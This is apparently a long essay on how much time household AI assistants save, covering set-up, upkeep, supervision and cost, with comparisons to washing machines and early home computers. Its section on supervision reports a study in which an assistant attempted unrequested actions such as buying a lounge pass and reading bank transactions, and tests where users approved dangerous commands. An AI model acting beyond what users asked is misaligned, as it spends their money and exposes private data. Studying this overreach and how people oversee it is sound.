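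A washing machine can save a lot of time on each load but much less for the household overall. If a load takes 41 minutes instead of 4 hours, but the family does three loads a week instead of one, its weekly washing time falls from 4 hours to about 2. A family that replaces its laundress with the same machine spends more time on washing than before. Both families may still be better off, the first with cleaner clothes and the second with more money, so a machine can be well worth buying even if it creates little free time.

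### Does the assistant finish the task?

The washing machine suggests a test for an AI assistant, which is whether it finishes the task or someone has to stand by. For each task,

time saved = time the task takes now − time spent instructing, standing by, checking and finishing

Time the assistant spends working alone does not count against the time saved, so an agent that takes an hour may save more time than a chatbot that answers in seconds. The table applies the test to two household tasks, using invented times. The chatbot only gives advice, while the agent can place orders and contact tradespeople.

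| Task | Time now | With a chatbot | With an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a week's meals and order the groceries | 50 min | 40 min | 20 min |
| Find a plumber and agree a time | 60 min | 50 min | 10 min |

For meal planning, the chatbot suggests dishes and writes a shopping list, and the agent also places the order, but neither cooks the food. With the chatbot, someone still has to look in the cupboards, correct the plan and enter the order, so it saves only 10 minutes. The agent still needs information about what is in the cupboards, and someone has to approve the basket. It saves half an hour a week, or 26 hours a year.

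A chatbot can suggest what to ask a plumber, but the phone calls take most of the time. An agent that makes the calls saves 50 minutes per repair, although someone still has to be at home to let the plumber in. A household with three repairs a year would save only two and a half hours, less than a tenth of the time it would save on meals. The saving may feel larger because the calls have to fit into working hours and a plumber may ring back during a meeting.

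Most home use of AI so far looks more like the chatbot column. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly 15 million interactions with Google's AI products from two weeks in April 2026. More than 86% of conversational use was outside work. Topics included household management, research before a purchase, interior design, and help with appliances and tools. These conversations mostly end in advice that a person then has to act on. The data also predate the launch of Muse.

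AI help with appliances can move work back into the home, as the washing machine did with laundry. If a family asks a chatbot why the dishwasher won't drain and then fixes it themselves, they save the repair bill but lose part of an afternoon. The few adults who have used AI instead of hiring someone may also have saved money and lost time.

AI may offer more where the existing alternative is slow or expensive. Iscenko and colleagues found that government services and civic obligations made up a share of AI use almost twenty times their share of people's time. Nearly half of the medical, legal, financial and government consultations took place outside nine-to-five hours, when the alternative was often to wait. These figures show where people want help, but the researchers acknowledge that a finished conversation does not prove that someone completed the task or saved any time.

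The study also values AI's help at home at about $100 billion a year in the United States, but this assumes that people save an average of 30 minutes a week. At $15 an hour, that is worth $390 a year per person, so about 256 million people, close to the whole adult population, would have to save that much time to reach the total. Fewer people would be needed if their time were worth more.

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to measuring these gains, using records of web browsing on home computers in more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. People may start using ChatGPT because something else in their lives has changed, such as losing a job, so simply comparing users with non-users would be misleading. Blank and colleagues therefore used each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, to predict how useful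 ChatGPT would be to that household, and compared households by that prediction. Adopting ChatGPT raised the leisure share of browsing time by about 30 percentage points and left the time spent on productive tasks, such as studying or looking for a job, unchanged. Using a model of how households divide their time, they infer that productive online tasks became 76% to 176% more efficient. At those rates, a task that used to take an hour would take between 22 and 34 minutes.

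There are reasons to doubt a gain that large. Time on productive tasks did not fall, so the extra leisure browsing probably replaced something outside the data, such as phone use or an offline activity. The estimated efficiency gain therefore depends heavily on the model. The estimates also imply that leisure browsing more than quadrupled, which is a large effect to attribute to a chatbot. The measure based on 2021 browsing only modestly predicted who adopted ChatGPT. A household one standard deviation higher on it was 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024.

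Even if the estimate is right, it applies only to tasks that people do on a home computer, not to cooking or cleaning. The data also end almost two years before Muse and dots reached the public. Any time these households saved came from using a chatbot that left them to finish the task themselves.

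## Installing an assistant: wiring, space, connections and existing devices

Mrs Verett could not have used an electric washer until a power line reached her farm, even if someone had given her one. AI assistants need much less from a home, but somebody still has to install them before they save any time. Installation can include preparing the building, connecting devices to the assistant, and linking accounts such as a calendar or email. A chatbot on a phone needs only an account, while a speaker that controls the lights needs some of all three.

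### Preparing the building

In 1920 most American families had no electricity at home, so they could not plug in a refrigerator even if they wanted one. Builders could wire a new house while its walls were still open. In an existing house, electricians had to thread cables behind the plaster or run them along its surface, and a tenant also needed the landlord's agreement.

Farms were further behind because power lines first had to reach them. In 1935, when the federal government set up the Rural Electrification Administration to finance rural lines, only about one American farm in ten had electricity, although most city homes did. Distance explains much of the gap. If a mile of line cost $1,500, each home's share would be $15 on a city street with 100 houses and $500 on a country road with three farms. That $500 is more than six times the $79.50 that the manufacturer Easy was asking for one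 of its washers in late 1930.

Some farm families without electricity used washing machines that ran on petrol, as Mrs Verett's old one did. Scott reports that in the mid-1930s sales of petrol washers grew much faster than sales of electric ones. Dealers sold the petrol machines in rural areas that usually had neither electricity nor a laundry nearby. These families evidently wanted a washing machine before the power line arrived.

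In cities, the obstacle was often space. Scott compares New England families earning $3,000–3,500 a year in cities of different sizes. In the largest cities, 8% had a powered washer, compared with 37% in large cities, 54% in medium-sized ones and 64% in small ones. Some washers were not much bigger than today's, but the rinse tubs they needed beside them could triple the space required. An apartment without a basement or a large kitchen often had no room for a washer and tubs.

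Small homes may not explain the whole difference. Commercial laundries were also more important in large cities, so families there had less need of a washer, and the survey can't separate the two effects. Servants are a less likely explanation, because New England had about the national average number of them per family. Where space was the problem, a price cut would have led few more families to buy a washer, because they had no room for the tubs.

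Phones and speakers need little new wiring or space, though a home's internet connection may not reach every room. Amazon says its new Echo Dot can partly fix this by extending an existing Wi-Fi network by up to 1,000 square feet. Space will matter again with robots, because they need room to move.

### Homes that become smart by accident

Connecting devices is a newer problem than wiring, but researchers foresaw it long before today's assistants. *At Home with Ubiquitous Computing* (Edwards and Grinter, 2001) set out seven challenges for the smart home, the first two of which concern installation. Researchers at the time were testing smart homes in purpose-built buildings, but Edwards and Grinter expected real families to add one device at a time to houses not designed for them. They called the result the "accidentally" smart home.

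In one example, a pair of wireless speakers connects, when first installed, to the nearest source of sound, which is the stereo next door. One family gets no sound from its own speakers in the morning, while the neighbours wake to a radio programme. Anyone could find the fault by following cables if the speakers had them, but with wireless speakers the family first has to know that a stereo can connect to speakers in another house.

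The second challenge is that devices from different makers may not work together. Edwards and Grinter point out that a device's programmers usually have to specify every other type of device it will connect to, including what that device is for and how to communicate with it. If each pair of devices needs its own arrangement, the work grows much faster than the number of devices. Five devices make 10 pairs, and 20 make 190. Companies are likely to cover the pairs that matter most to them, such as pairs of their own products, and leave the household with what Edwards and Grinter call "islands of functionality".

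If an assistant acts as a hub, 20 devices need only 20 connections, instead of the 190 needed to connect every pair. But the assistant and each device still need a common language. Edwards and Grinter doubted that standards alone could provide one, because nobody could define a standard in advance for every kind of device companies might invent.

Matter, a standard that Amazon, Apple, Google, Samsung and many other companies developed, is the industry's main attempt to make different companies' products work together. Since its release in 2022, it has given common devices such as lights, locks and thermostats a shared set of commands, so the same bulb can work with assistants from several companies. Users can usually add a device by scanning a code. Matter helps a good deal in simple cases, such as turning on one company's lamp with another company's speaker.

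Matter still has the weakness that Edwards and Grinter described, because it has to add each category of device separately. It didn't support cameras, for example, until late 2025. A maker's special features often work only in its own app, and an older device gains nothing from Matter unless its maker updates it. The standard also can't determine what should happen when two devices act on conflicting instructions.

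Many devices therefore still connect through their makers' servers. iAfrica reports that Google's smart home system includes more than 800 million devices, made by Google and others, connected through Matter or "cloud-to-cloud" links. With a cloud-to-cloud link, a request to turn off a lamp goes from Google's servers to the lamp maker's servers before it reaches the lamp. The household generally needs an account with each company, and the lamp may not respond if either company's servers are down. The 800 million figure combines both kinds of connection, so it doesn't show how widely people use Matter.

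### Five devices and four apps

Executives at Google and Amazon have acknowledged that the original smart home appealed only to the few people with the skill to configure one. Anish Kattukaran, who oversees Google's home devices, said his own family had never bothered with one because it took too much work. Both companies expected AI to make set-up much easier.

In March 2026, the month after Alexa+ opened to all American customers, a New York Times reporter connected five accessories from three makers to a $150 Echo Show, an Amazon speaker with a screen. The setup took four apps, one from Amazon and one from each of the three makers. The Star's *The smart home never quite worked. Now it’s getting an AI reboot* reprints the results.

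Alexa+ could not control the two WiZ light bulbs until the reporter had installed the WiZ app and created an account, but adding them to the Alexa app after that was easy. The reporter asked for the porch light to go off at 10 p.m., and Alexa+ created a routine that worked. When the reporter asked for the bedroom light to fade over an hour, Alexa+ accepted the request but turned the light off at once. Amazon said it was fixing a bug that affected dimming.

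A door sensor from TP-Link needed another app. The reporter, who often forgot to close the back door after letting the dogs out, asked for an alert whenever it stayed open for more than 30 minutes. The alarm worked in a test, but a few hours later it went off while the door was closed. The nanny, who had no part in choosing the device, had just put a toddler down for a nap.

The garage motion sensor, also made by TP-Link, kept sending alerts when the reporter's wife used her exercise bike. The reporter wanted alerts only during a two-week trip later that month. According to Alexa+, its routines could not handle specific dates, so the reporter would have to turn the sensor on by hand before each trip.

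The last device, a water leak detector from Kidde, would not start until the reporter had verified an account by email. The email did not arrive, so the reporter called customer service, which confirmed an internal problem. The email came a day later, so verification presumably took longer than placing the detector under the sink.

A test in one reporter's house can't show how often such faults occur, and Amazon has had months to improve Alexa+ since then. The test is more useful for showing where the difficulties came from. Amazon could fix the dimming bug and let routines use dates, but it could not send Kidde's email or, by itself, remove the need for the other companies' apps. The reporter had been testing home products for more than a decade and still found it frustrating, so a beginner might well have given up. Daniel Rausch, the Amazon vice president in charge of Alexa, said that customers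 were using smart home features more with Alexa+, but gave no figure.

### Assistants that arrive by update

Households that already own a speaker can often skip most of this work when a new assistant comes out. Amazon has replaced Alexa with Alexa+ on existing devices, and Google is replacing Google Assistant with Gemini for Home. Some of the dates in the table come from the companies' announcements. Others come from Thurrott (2026) for Mexico, MacRumors' *Amazon's Alexa+ Arrives in the UK, Free During Early Access* (2026), Quintet's *Amazon Just Opened Alexa+ to All Canadians. Here’s What’s Changed* (2026), and GadgetBond's *Amazon launches Alexa+ in India* (2026). Rijo's *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+* (2026) covers the update for Fire TV, Amazon's range of televisions and streaming devices. BGR's *You Can Access Gemini On Google Home Right Now* and 9to5Google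 describe the Gemini rollout. "Early access" means a company lets some users in before the general release.

| Date | Assistant | Where | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Alexa+ | United States | Early access began; tens of millions eventually joined | Amazon |
| Autumn 2025 | Alexa+ | Canada | Early access began | Quintet |
| 28 Oct 2025 | Gemini for Home | United States | Early access on speakers and displays, for paying subscribers first | 9to5Google |
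| 9 Dec 2025 | Gemini for Home | Early access countries | Google promised invitations within 24 hours of a request | BGR |
| 22 Jan 2026 | Alexa+ | Mexico | Early access, in waves | Thurrott |
| Feb 2026 | Alexa+ | United States | Open to everyone | Rijo |
| 19 Mar 2026 | Alexa+ | United Kingdom | Early access | MacRumors |
| Spring 2026 | Gemini for Home | 16 more countries | Early access | 9to5Google |
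| 11 June 2026 | Alexa+ | Canada | Open to everyone | Quintet |
| 19 Aug 2026 | Alexa+ | United States | Automatic update for compatible Fire TV devices | Rijo |
| 16 Sept 2026 | Alexa+ | India | Early access | GadgetBond |
| 29 Oct 2026 | Alexa+ | Japan | Early access | Amazon |

By the end of October, Alexa+ had reached 13 countries, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Austria, Brazil and Australia. Amazon (2026) plans to add more than 10 others in 2027.

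Most of the hardware was already in place. Amazon counts more than 600 million Alexa devices, and Stuff's *Amazon’s Alexa+ will run on almost all devices* reported in January 2026 that 97% of the devices Amazon had sold could run the new assistant. If the same share applies to all 600 million, about 582 million devices could run it. The number of households that can use it must be much lower, because many homes have several devices, some devices may be unused, and others are in countries that don't have Alexa+ yet. Google gave no comparable total but said that Gemini for Home would work on every speaker and display it had made since 2016.

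An American Prime member with an Echo can install Alexa+ just by saying "Alexa, upgrade to Alexa+", according to Amazon (2026). Amazon updates compatible American Fire TV devices automatically, whether or not the owner has Prime, so a family may find a new assistant on its television without having decided to install one. Amazon had sold nearly 300 million Fire TV devices worldwide by September 2025, though the automatic update reaches only some of them.

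Google has asked its users to do more. *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* tells them to request early access in the Google Home app, wait for a notification, follow prompts and acknowledge some disclosures. They cannot use a work account. Some people could not sign up because of a setting in Google Groups, an unrelated discussion service. They had to go to its website and check that other people could add them to groups.

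The Google upgrade also applies to the whole home, and nobody can reverse it. When one person accepts it, every compatible speaker and display switches to Gemini for Home, including any the household buys later. The family doesn't have to set up each speaker separately, but a partner or child who preferred the old assistant loses it too. The household may therefore spend longer discussing the upgrade than the few minutes needed to set it up.

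Rollouts delivered by update have still taken months. In Canada, Alexa+ took more than half a year to go from early access to general release. Gemini for Home had reached 20 countries by August 2026, ten months after its American launch, but was still in early access. BGR notes that companies want to find faults with a limited group first. They also have to adapt the assistant to each country. For the British version of Alexa+, Amazon employed linguists and speech scientists in Cambridge so that it would understand words such as "knackered". Owners of existing devices did not always get access first. In Britain, buyers of a new Echo got early access, while people with older compatible devices had to register for an invitation.

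Preparing individual homes caused much of the delay in the spread of washing machines and electricity. When an assistant arrives through an update, more of the delay comes from the company, which can reach millions of homes at once when it is ready. The company can also keep improving the assistant afterward. In late November 2026, for example, Google finished releasing an update that made common Gemini for Home commands faster (Keverenge, 2026, *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats*).

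But an update can only use the devices already in the home. Most American adults have no smart speaker, and a better assistant can't turn off a porch light that has an ordinary bulb. Amazon's customer total for the new Alexa doesn't show how many speakers have been upgraded, because the new Alexa includes the shopping assistant, which people can use without a speaker.

### How much of the installation can AI do?

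Rausch has said that Amazon wants to eliminate "the role of home IT administrator". If assistants keep improving, they might soon install themselves and everything else in the house. They already do some of the setup. Alexa+ turned a spoken request into a working routine for the porch light, and Google's *Get started with Gemini for Home features* describes a tool that creates an automation from a typed description. People may no longer need to learn how to program a routine if they can describe what they want.

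AI may also weaken one of Edwards and Grinter's objections to relying on standards. In the research systems they described, software passed messages between devices in a common format, but a person had to decide what the messages meant or when to use a device. A language model could do some of this. For example, it could read the description of an unfamiliar leak detector and infer that an alert at night should wake someone, even if no programmer had planned for that combination. But it can only use the commands that a device accepts, so it couldn't control a bulb that takes instructions only from its maker's app, even if it could work out what the bulb does.

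Accounts are a harder case. A personal agent that can browse the web and read email could fill in a registration form, wait for the verification message and click the link. With Kidde, this would have spared the reporter some waiting, though the email would have arrived no sooner. But the user would first have to link another account, the mailbox, and give the agent any passwords it needed, which some people will refuse to do.

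Other companies may refuse as well. A device maker may insist on its own app to keep direct contact with its customers or sell them a subscription. Companies may also prefer their own assistants to a competitor's. Amazon, for instance, has blocked Meta's Muse, as Constantin reported. A more capable agent may be better at using the services open to it, but it still needs permission to use the rest. Agreements between companies, or rules that require them to open their devices to competing assistants, could do more to widen access than a better model.

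Someone also has to do the physical work, such as screwing in the bulb, sticking the sensor to the door and putting the leak detector under the sink. An assistant can give instructions, and perhaps check the result through a camera, but without a robot it can't do these jobs. Most take only a few minutes, but fitting a new lock or thermostat may take much longer, and a tenant may have to ask the landlord.

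In the earlier example of an agent costing $20 a month, using AI to remove all six hours of set-up would lower the break-even point only from about an hour and 25 minutes saved each week to about an hour and 18 minutes. This calculation probably understates how much of an obstacle set-up is, because a household has to do the work before it knows how much time the agent will save, and half-finished work may be worth nothing. Still, a family that expects to save two hours every week has a good reason to spend an afternoon on set-up.

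Set-up time matters more when the convenience is small. If a routine for the porch light saves someone ten seconds a night, it saves about an hour a year. It would take six months to make up for half an hour spent setting up the bulb, the app and the account. If set-up took five minutes, it would take one month. AI that makes installation easier could therefore increase adoption of connected lights and sensors, which many households have never thought worth the trouble, more than adoption of agents that already save them hours.

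## Learning to use an assistant and keeping it working

A household sets up an assistant once but has to maintain it for as long as the assistant is in use. In the earlier example, set-up takes six hours and upkeep takes half an hour a week, so after 12 weeks the household has spent as long on upkeep as on set-up. Upkeep is also harder to judge in advance, because a buyer can see the boxes and cables but not the settings that will need changing in winter.

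### A home without a systems administrator

Offices often pay someone to keep the computers working. Homes have no such person, which Edwards and Grinter listed as the third of their challenges for the smart home. In 2001 owners of home computers were already installing and removing software and upgrading hardware. As permanent internet connections spread, they also had to manage a network and its security, which few people understood. Many people can't or won't do their own plumbing or wiring, so Edwards and Grinter expected that in practice nobody would administer the smart home.

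They pointed to two kinds of product that people use without any such expertise. An appliance, such as a microwave oven, does one job with simple controls. It rarely breaks, and when it does, the owner calls a repairer. A utility, such as the telephone network, keeps most of its complexity outside the home. Someone with an old rotary telephone can call a mobile phone because the telephone company has upgraded its network.

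Both models have weaknesses. An appliance may stop being simple once it has to work with a dozen other devices. A utility has to be able to diagnose and update equipment remotely, and Edwards and Grinter worried that the kid next door might gain the same access.

Personal agents are more like a utility than an appliance. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta gives each Muse user a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs in the cloud. Each of OpenAI's Dots agents also has its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). The household needs only a phone or a browser, and nobody has to install anything when the company improves the agent. A smart speaker also depends on a company's servers, even though it looks like an appliance. The household therefore relies on the company to maintain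 the service. Some thermostats stopped working once they no longer received software updates, according to The Star.

Edwards and Grinter argued that households would still have to do some administration whether the technology was designed as an appliance or run as a utility, because neither the appliance's designer nor the utility can know how a particular family lives. An agent that shops and answers email needs details that a telephone company never did, such as who may spend money and when the baby sleeps. The family has to supply these details and keep them up to date.

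### Living with home automation

For *Home Automation in the Wild* (2011), Brush, Lee and colleagues visited 14 households that had home automation. The technology had been on sale for more than three decades but had not spread widely. The interviews pointed to four barriers: a high cost of ownership, inflexibility, difficulty managing the system and difficulty securing it. Brush and colleagues suggested designing systems that need no structural changes to the house, offering security settings that people can choose with confidence, and making devices easier to combine.

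These households had used their systems for a long time, so they could describe problems that appear only after installation. But Hargreaves, Wilson and Hauxwell-Baldwin (2017) point out in *Learning to live in a smart home* that studies of this kind have mostly covered enthusiasts. If enthusiasts found their systems hard to manage, other people would probably find them harder. The interviews can't show which of the four barriers mattered most to people who never bought a system.

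Hargreaves and colleagues followed a more ordinary group of ten households in Loughborough, England, for nine months. Only one participant claimed to be an early adopter. The households received radiator thermostats, door and motion sensors, and plugs that could switch appliances on and off, and eight also got a remote control for their heating. The research team and heating engineers installed everything, so the families mostly had to learn to use the equipment and keep it working. The researchers interviewed them before installation, again within two months (except for one household), and once more after six to nine months.

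These households did less with their systems over time. Most stopped checking the door and window sensors regularly and stopped using timers for the lights when they were away. Two went back to controlling everything by hand. By the end, three households found the systems helpful and had come to depend on them, five used them irregularly and often disliked them, and two had rejected them. Even the three that found them helpful had not mastered the advanced features. They mostly used heating schedules and checked remotely whether a light was on or a window open.

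Several households did not use the equipment at first, sometimes for months. Some were waiting for cold weather, while others had not found time to learn the software or did not know what to use it for. One participant said it had taken months to realise where the system was useful. An AI assistant would make the software easier to operate, but it would help less if people can't think of anything to ask for.

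One household member, usually a man with some interest in computers, generally drove the decision to join the trial, but the main user tended to be whoever was at home most. In five households that person was also the most technically skilled, and those households used more of the automation. Access also mattered. One woman ignored the systems that ran on her partner's computer, but checked the heating almost daily once she had an app on her own phone.

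Automation also created new work. A software developer in the trial recalled setting the heating and leaving it for six months, but said the family now "more often tweak and administer it". In a retired couple's home, the wife changed a setting by hand and her husband changed it back online, neither knowing what the other had done. They argued about it and eventually abandoned the system.

Ten households are too few to show how common each outcome is, and some of the five reluctant users might have given up sooner outside a trial. The equipment was also much more awkward than today's assistants. Still, the trial shows that installing the equipment for people does not guarantee that they will use it regularly.

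### Learning from people who already know

The Loughborough households had few people to turn to for help, because friends and relatives rarely knew anything about the systems, and plumbers and electricians often lacked the skills. Early buyers of home computers needed help too. In *Evidence on Learning and Network Externalities in the Diffusion of Home Computers*, Goolsbee and Klenow (1999) tried to measure how much difference having owners nearby made.

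A postal survey in December 1997 covered more than 110,000 American households. Of those that had no computer at the end of 1996, 7.8% bought one during 1997. After allowing for differences in income, education, age and other characteristics, a household was about 1 percentage point more likely to buy if computer ownership in its city was 10 points higher. Compared with the 7.8% average, that is about an eighth more buyers.

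The effect builds on itself, because each new owner may help to produce others. Goolsbee and Klenow's model can be written as

share of non-owners who buy in a year = a + 0.1 × F

where F is the share of households that already own a computer and a covers every other reason to buy, such as a lower price. With average ownership of about 40% in 1996, the second term comes to 4 points, or about half of the year's purchases. If a stayed at 4%, the share buying would rise from 8% to 10% by the time ownership reached 60%. This is the epidemic model of adoption with an allowance for people who would have bought without any help.

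An alternative explanation is that similar people live near each other. Silicon Valley, for example, has many computer owners, and its non-owners may also like technology more than most people do. Goolsbee and Klenow tested this explanation in several ways.

They first added measures of each household's taste for technology, including which of seven electronic products it owned, how much television the respondent watched and how strongly they agreed with statements such as "I like technology". If a hidden taste for technology explained the pattern, adding these measures should have lowered the estimate, but it stayed at 0.10. Living among people with many video recorders or stereos also did not make a household more likely to buy a computer.

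They also replaced each city's actual ownership with the level its residents' characteristics would predict. Families with children, for example, were more likely to own computers. If nearby owners matter, a childless household should be more likely to buy when it lives among families with children, and the results fitted this. The estimate was again about 0.1. Predicting ownership from the local climate alone, which attracts people with higher incomes, gave a larger but less precise estimate of 0.16. These estimates could still be wrong if people who like technology chose where to live partly by its climate or its share of families.

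The most persuasive test compares different kinds of owner. The estimate was 0.14 for people who used a computer more than 20 days a month and roughly zero for light users. It was also much higher for people who had owned several computers than for those on their first. These results point away from the rival explanation, that similarity between owners and non-owners explains the pattern. Light users are probably more like non-owners than heavy users are, so if that explanation were right, the number of light users in a city should be the better predictor of new purchases. The figures for light users and first-time owners are imprecise, so the true contrasts may be smaller.

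The influence seems to pass mainly between people who know each other. Households still without a computer at the end of 1997 rated their chance of buying one in the next year at about 25% on average. Those whose friends and family all had one rated their chance about 21 points higher than those whose friends and family had none. Once Goolsbee and Klenow took friends and family into account, local ownership made little difference. This is weaker evidence of cause and effect, though, because friends may resemble each other even more than neighbours do.

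Some of the effect may come from email rather than learning. It was strongest where many owners used email, and a computer is more useful to someone who has people to write to. An assistant that orders groceries is useful even if no neighbour has one, so local ownership may matter less for its spread.

If the learning part of the effect carries over to assistants, the number of experienced users should matter more than the number of accounts. It would help a household to have a friend who has already learned how to get a grocery order right, and a software update can't provide one. Assistants can partly make up for the lack of such a friend by explaining their own settings at any hour, which no home computer could do in 1997.

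### Does AI remove the upkeep?

Amazon aims to end the role of "home IT administrator," which includes both installation and upkeep. Alexa+ has made some progress. A Consumer Reports reviewer who tested it with family called it a big step forward for controlling a smart home, despite occasional odd glitches. Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026) lists setting up routines among the things customers now do with the assistant, but doesn't give a figure for how many do it.

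As routines become easier to create, people may create more of them, and each one can keep running after it stops being useful. A family with a routine that switches the porch light off at 10 p.m. has to remember to change it when someone starts working late. The change is easy if they can work out which routine controls the light.

Personal agents bring new chores because they act through a family's accounts. The help page for OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* recommends enabling only the apps that a task needs, reviewing permissions regularly, clearing browser data after sensitive sessions and stopping any task that looks suspicious. It also warns against open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything", though overworked parents might want to make exactly that kind of request. Tom's Guide published *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* two days after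 dots reached the $20 plan. In it, Amanda Caswell is happy to let AI find a better deal on the internet bill but not to let it sign her up with a new provider.

Some of this is the security work that Edwards and Grinter thought few households could do. The rest is more like supervising an employee, and it can use up the time the agent was meant to save. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said following an agent's reasoning too closely turns the user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

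### How much supervision people give

The study closest to household use is Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). In August 2026, 113 American adults who did not work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which the day's tasks required. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions.

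Yan compared three ways of giving permission. Some participants approved or refused every action. For others, an AI model allowed routine actions and referred the rest to the participant. The remaining participants set four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Who decided | Prompts during the day | Time spent | Unrequested actions blocked |
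|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18 | 142 seconds | 60% |
| An AI model, then the user | 10 | 120 seconds | 54% |
| The user's standing rules, then the user | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules | 40% |

With the AI model, participants saw 44% fewer prompts but spent only 15% less time, perhaps because the remaining decisions were harder. If every day were like the simulated one, approving each action would take about 17 minutes a week, not counting time spent checking the finished work. That is more than half of the 30 minutes allowed for all upkeep in the earlier example.

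Standing rules can reduce upkeep when they settle decisions in advance, but participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything. Part of that gap arises because people who had chosen "never" did not see those prompts, so the people who answered them were more permissive. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the standing-rules group, so assignment was not fully random.

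Approving an unrequested action is not always a mistake. Most participants in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Participants were also spending imaginary money, and might have been more careful with their own.

Larger studies of programmers suggest that attention fades with practice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the AI company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the company replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

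Anthropic had a product to promote, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. But the decline over a session fits other evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports that users of coding agents may face hundreds of prompts in one session, and that some turn the prompts off. Of the 290 incident reports it analysed, 80 involved actions that users had approved automatically. A family's agent would probably ask far less often, so habit might take longer to set in.

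Experienced users still supervise, but they do it differently. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that in an earlier Anthropic study of the same coding agent, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the figure passed 40% by the time they had used it 750 times. Yet Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupted the agent more often. They had moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, which requires some idea of what trouble looks like. That may be harder for a parent whose agent is handling an insurance claim than for a programmer, who can often tell when code is going wrong.

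In the decision rule, careless approval lowers upkeep but raises the expected losses from failures. A household that approves everything may believe its agent needs no supervision until it buys the wrong thing. Better automated review could lower both upkeep and expected losses. In October Anthropic announced that it would make such review the default in most of its Claude apps, not just the coding agent. People may also supervise better when they make fewer, larger decisions. The coding agent's users rejected only 3% of individual permission requests, but 39% of the plans it presented for approval.

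Automated review is probably better at recognising danger than at recognising what a particular family wants. The AI model in Yan's experiment referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, along with three that the tasks required. It could not tell whether this traveller would like a lounge pass. An agent may learn such preferences over time, but someone has to correct it while it learns.

### When family members disagree

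A household also has to decide whose preferences the agent should follow. *Socially aware requirements for smart home* (2006) summed up the problem as "Families are plural. Most systems are singular." In its fieldwork with families in which both partners worked full-time, it could be unclear whose job a chore was, and family members' rules for something like the thermostat did not always agree. Mennicken, Vermeulen and Huang, in *From Today's Augmented Houses to Tomorrow's Smart Homes*, give the example of parents who want to save energy while their children want to be as comfortable as possible.

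Personal agents so far mostly serve individuals. Meta launched Muse for people aged 18 and over (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026), and each user gets a separate virtual machine, so two parents may have two agents. If one agent books a car repair for Thursday afternoon and the other accepts a dentist's appointment across town for the same time, they can catch the clash and suggest another day, provided they can see both calendars. But if the dentist has no other appointment for a month and the car's brakes are failing, the parents have to decide between themselves.

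Household members may also disagree about what the agent can do without asking. One parent may want it to reorder anything under $50 on its own, while the other wants to see every purchase. The stricter rule creates more prompts, but the looser one may start an argument when the bill arrives. Someone who lives alone doesn't have to settle these rules with anyone, though they may also have fewer chores to hand over.

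## What an assistant costs, who pays, and why some households wait

Parents who cannot agree on what an agent may spend could each sign up for their own, but two subscriptions at $20 a month cost $480 a year. A household that wants a speaker or robot must also pay for the device before knowing how useful it will be. Any new kind of product takes time to learn. Buying too early can also be expensive, because a better or cheaper version may come out a few months later. Buyers of home computers in the 1990s had most of the same worries, and Prince's study estimates how much difference those worries made.

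### The learning cost of a first computer

Prince used surveys that questioned the same American households two years in a row, about 29,000 in 1998 and 1999 and another 19,000 in 2000 and 2001. From the answers he could tell what computer each household owned at the start of a year and whether it then bought one. In 2001, 20% of the households that had a computer bought a new one, but only 8% of those without one bought their first. This is surprising, since a first computer should make more difference to a household than a faster replacement.

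Prince's explanation is that only first-time buyers face the learning cost. In his model, a household decides each year whether to buy a low-, medium- or high-quality computer or none at all. For a household without a computer, and leaving out a random term for whatever the survey missed, the comparison is roughly

buying now = vq − p − c + 0.9 × (value of owning this computer next year)

waiting = 0.9 × (value of still having no computer next year)

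Here q is the computer's quality, v is what each unit of quality is worth to the household in a year, p is the price and c is the learning cost. The 0.9 means a gain next year counts for 90% of the same gain this year. Starting next year without a computer still has some value, because the household can then buy a better one.

Prince estimated the values of v and c that best matched households' actual purchases. The estimated learning cost was $2,938 in 1999 and $2,234 in 2001. About two-thirds of the computers households owned at the start of 1999 had cost less than $2,000, so by this estimate learning was a bigger obstacle than the price.

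Prince inferred the estimate from how reluctant non-owners were to buy a computer, so it may include other reasons for not wanting one, such as having no use for it. By 1999 many of the most interested households had already bought one, and the rest had probably always been less interested. The true cost of learning was therefore probably lower than $2,938, though it could still have been large.

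Households also differed widely in how much they valued a better computer. In 1999, an extra 200 MHz of processor speed was worth $392 to large, young, well-educated households with high incomes, but only $34 to people over 60 who lived alone, had little education and earned less than $20,000. The extra speed cost roughly $250 to $450, so it gave most of the second group no reason to buy.

### Why a deadline brings in buyers

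Prince quotes the economist Nathan Rosenberg's warning that a buyer may be choosing "a soon-to-be-obsolete technology". Suppose a household would gain $50 by buying a computer this year and $100 by buying a better one next year. If the household values next year's gain at 90% of the same gain today, the $100 is worth $90 now, so it waits. The table adds a $200 subsidy for first-time buyers to this invented example.

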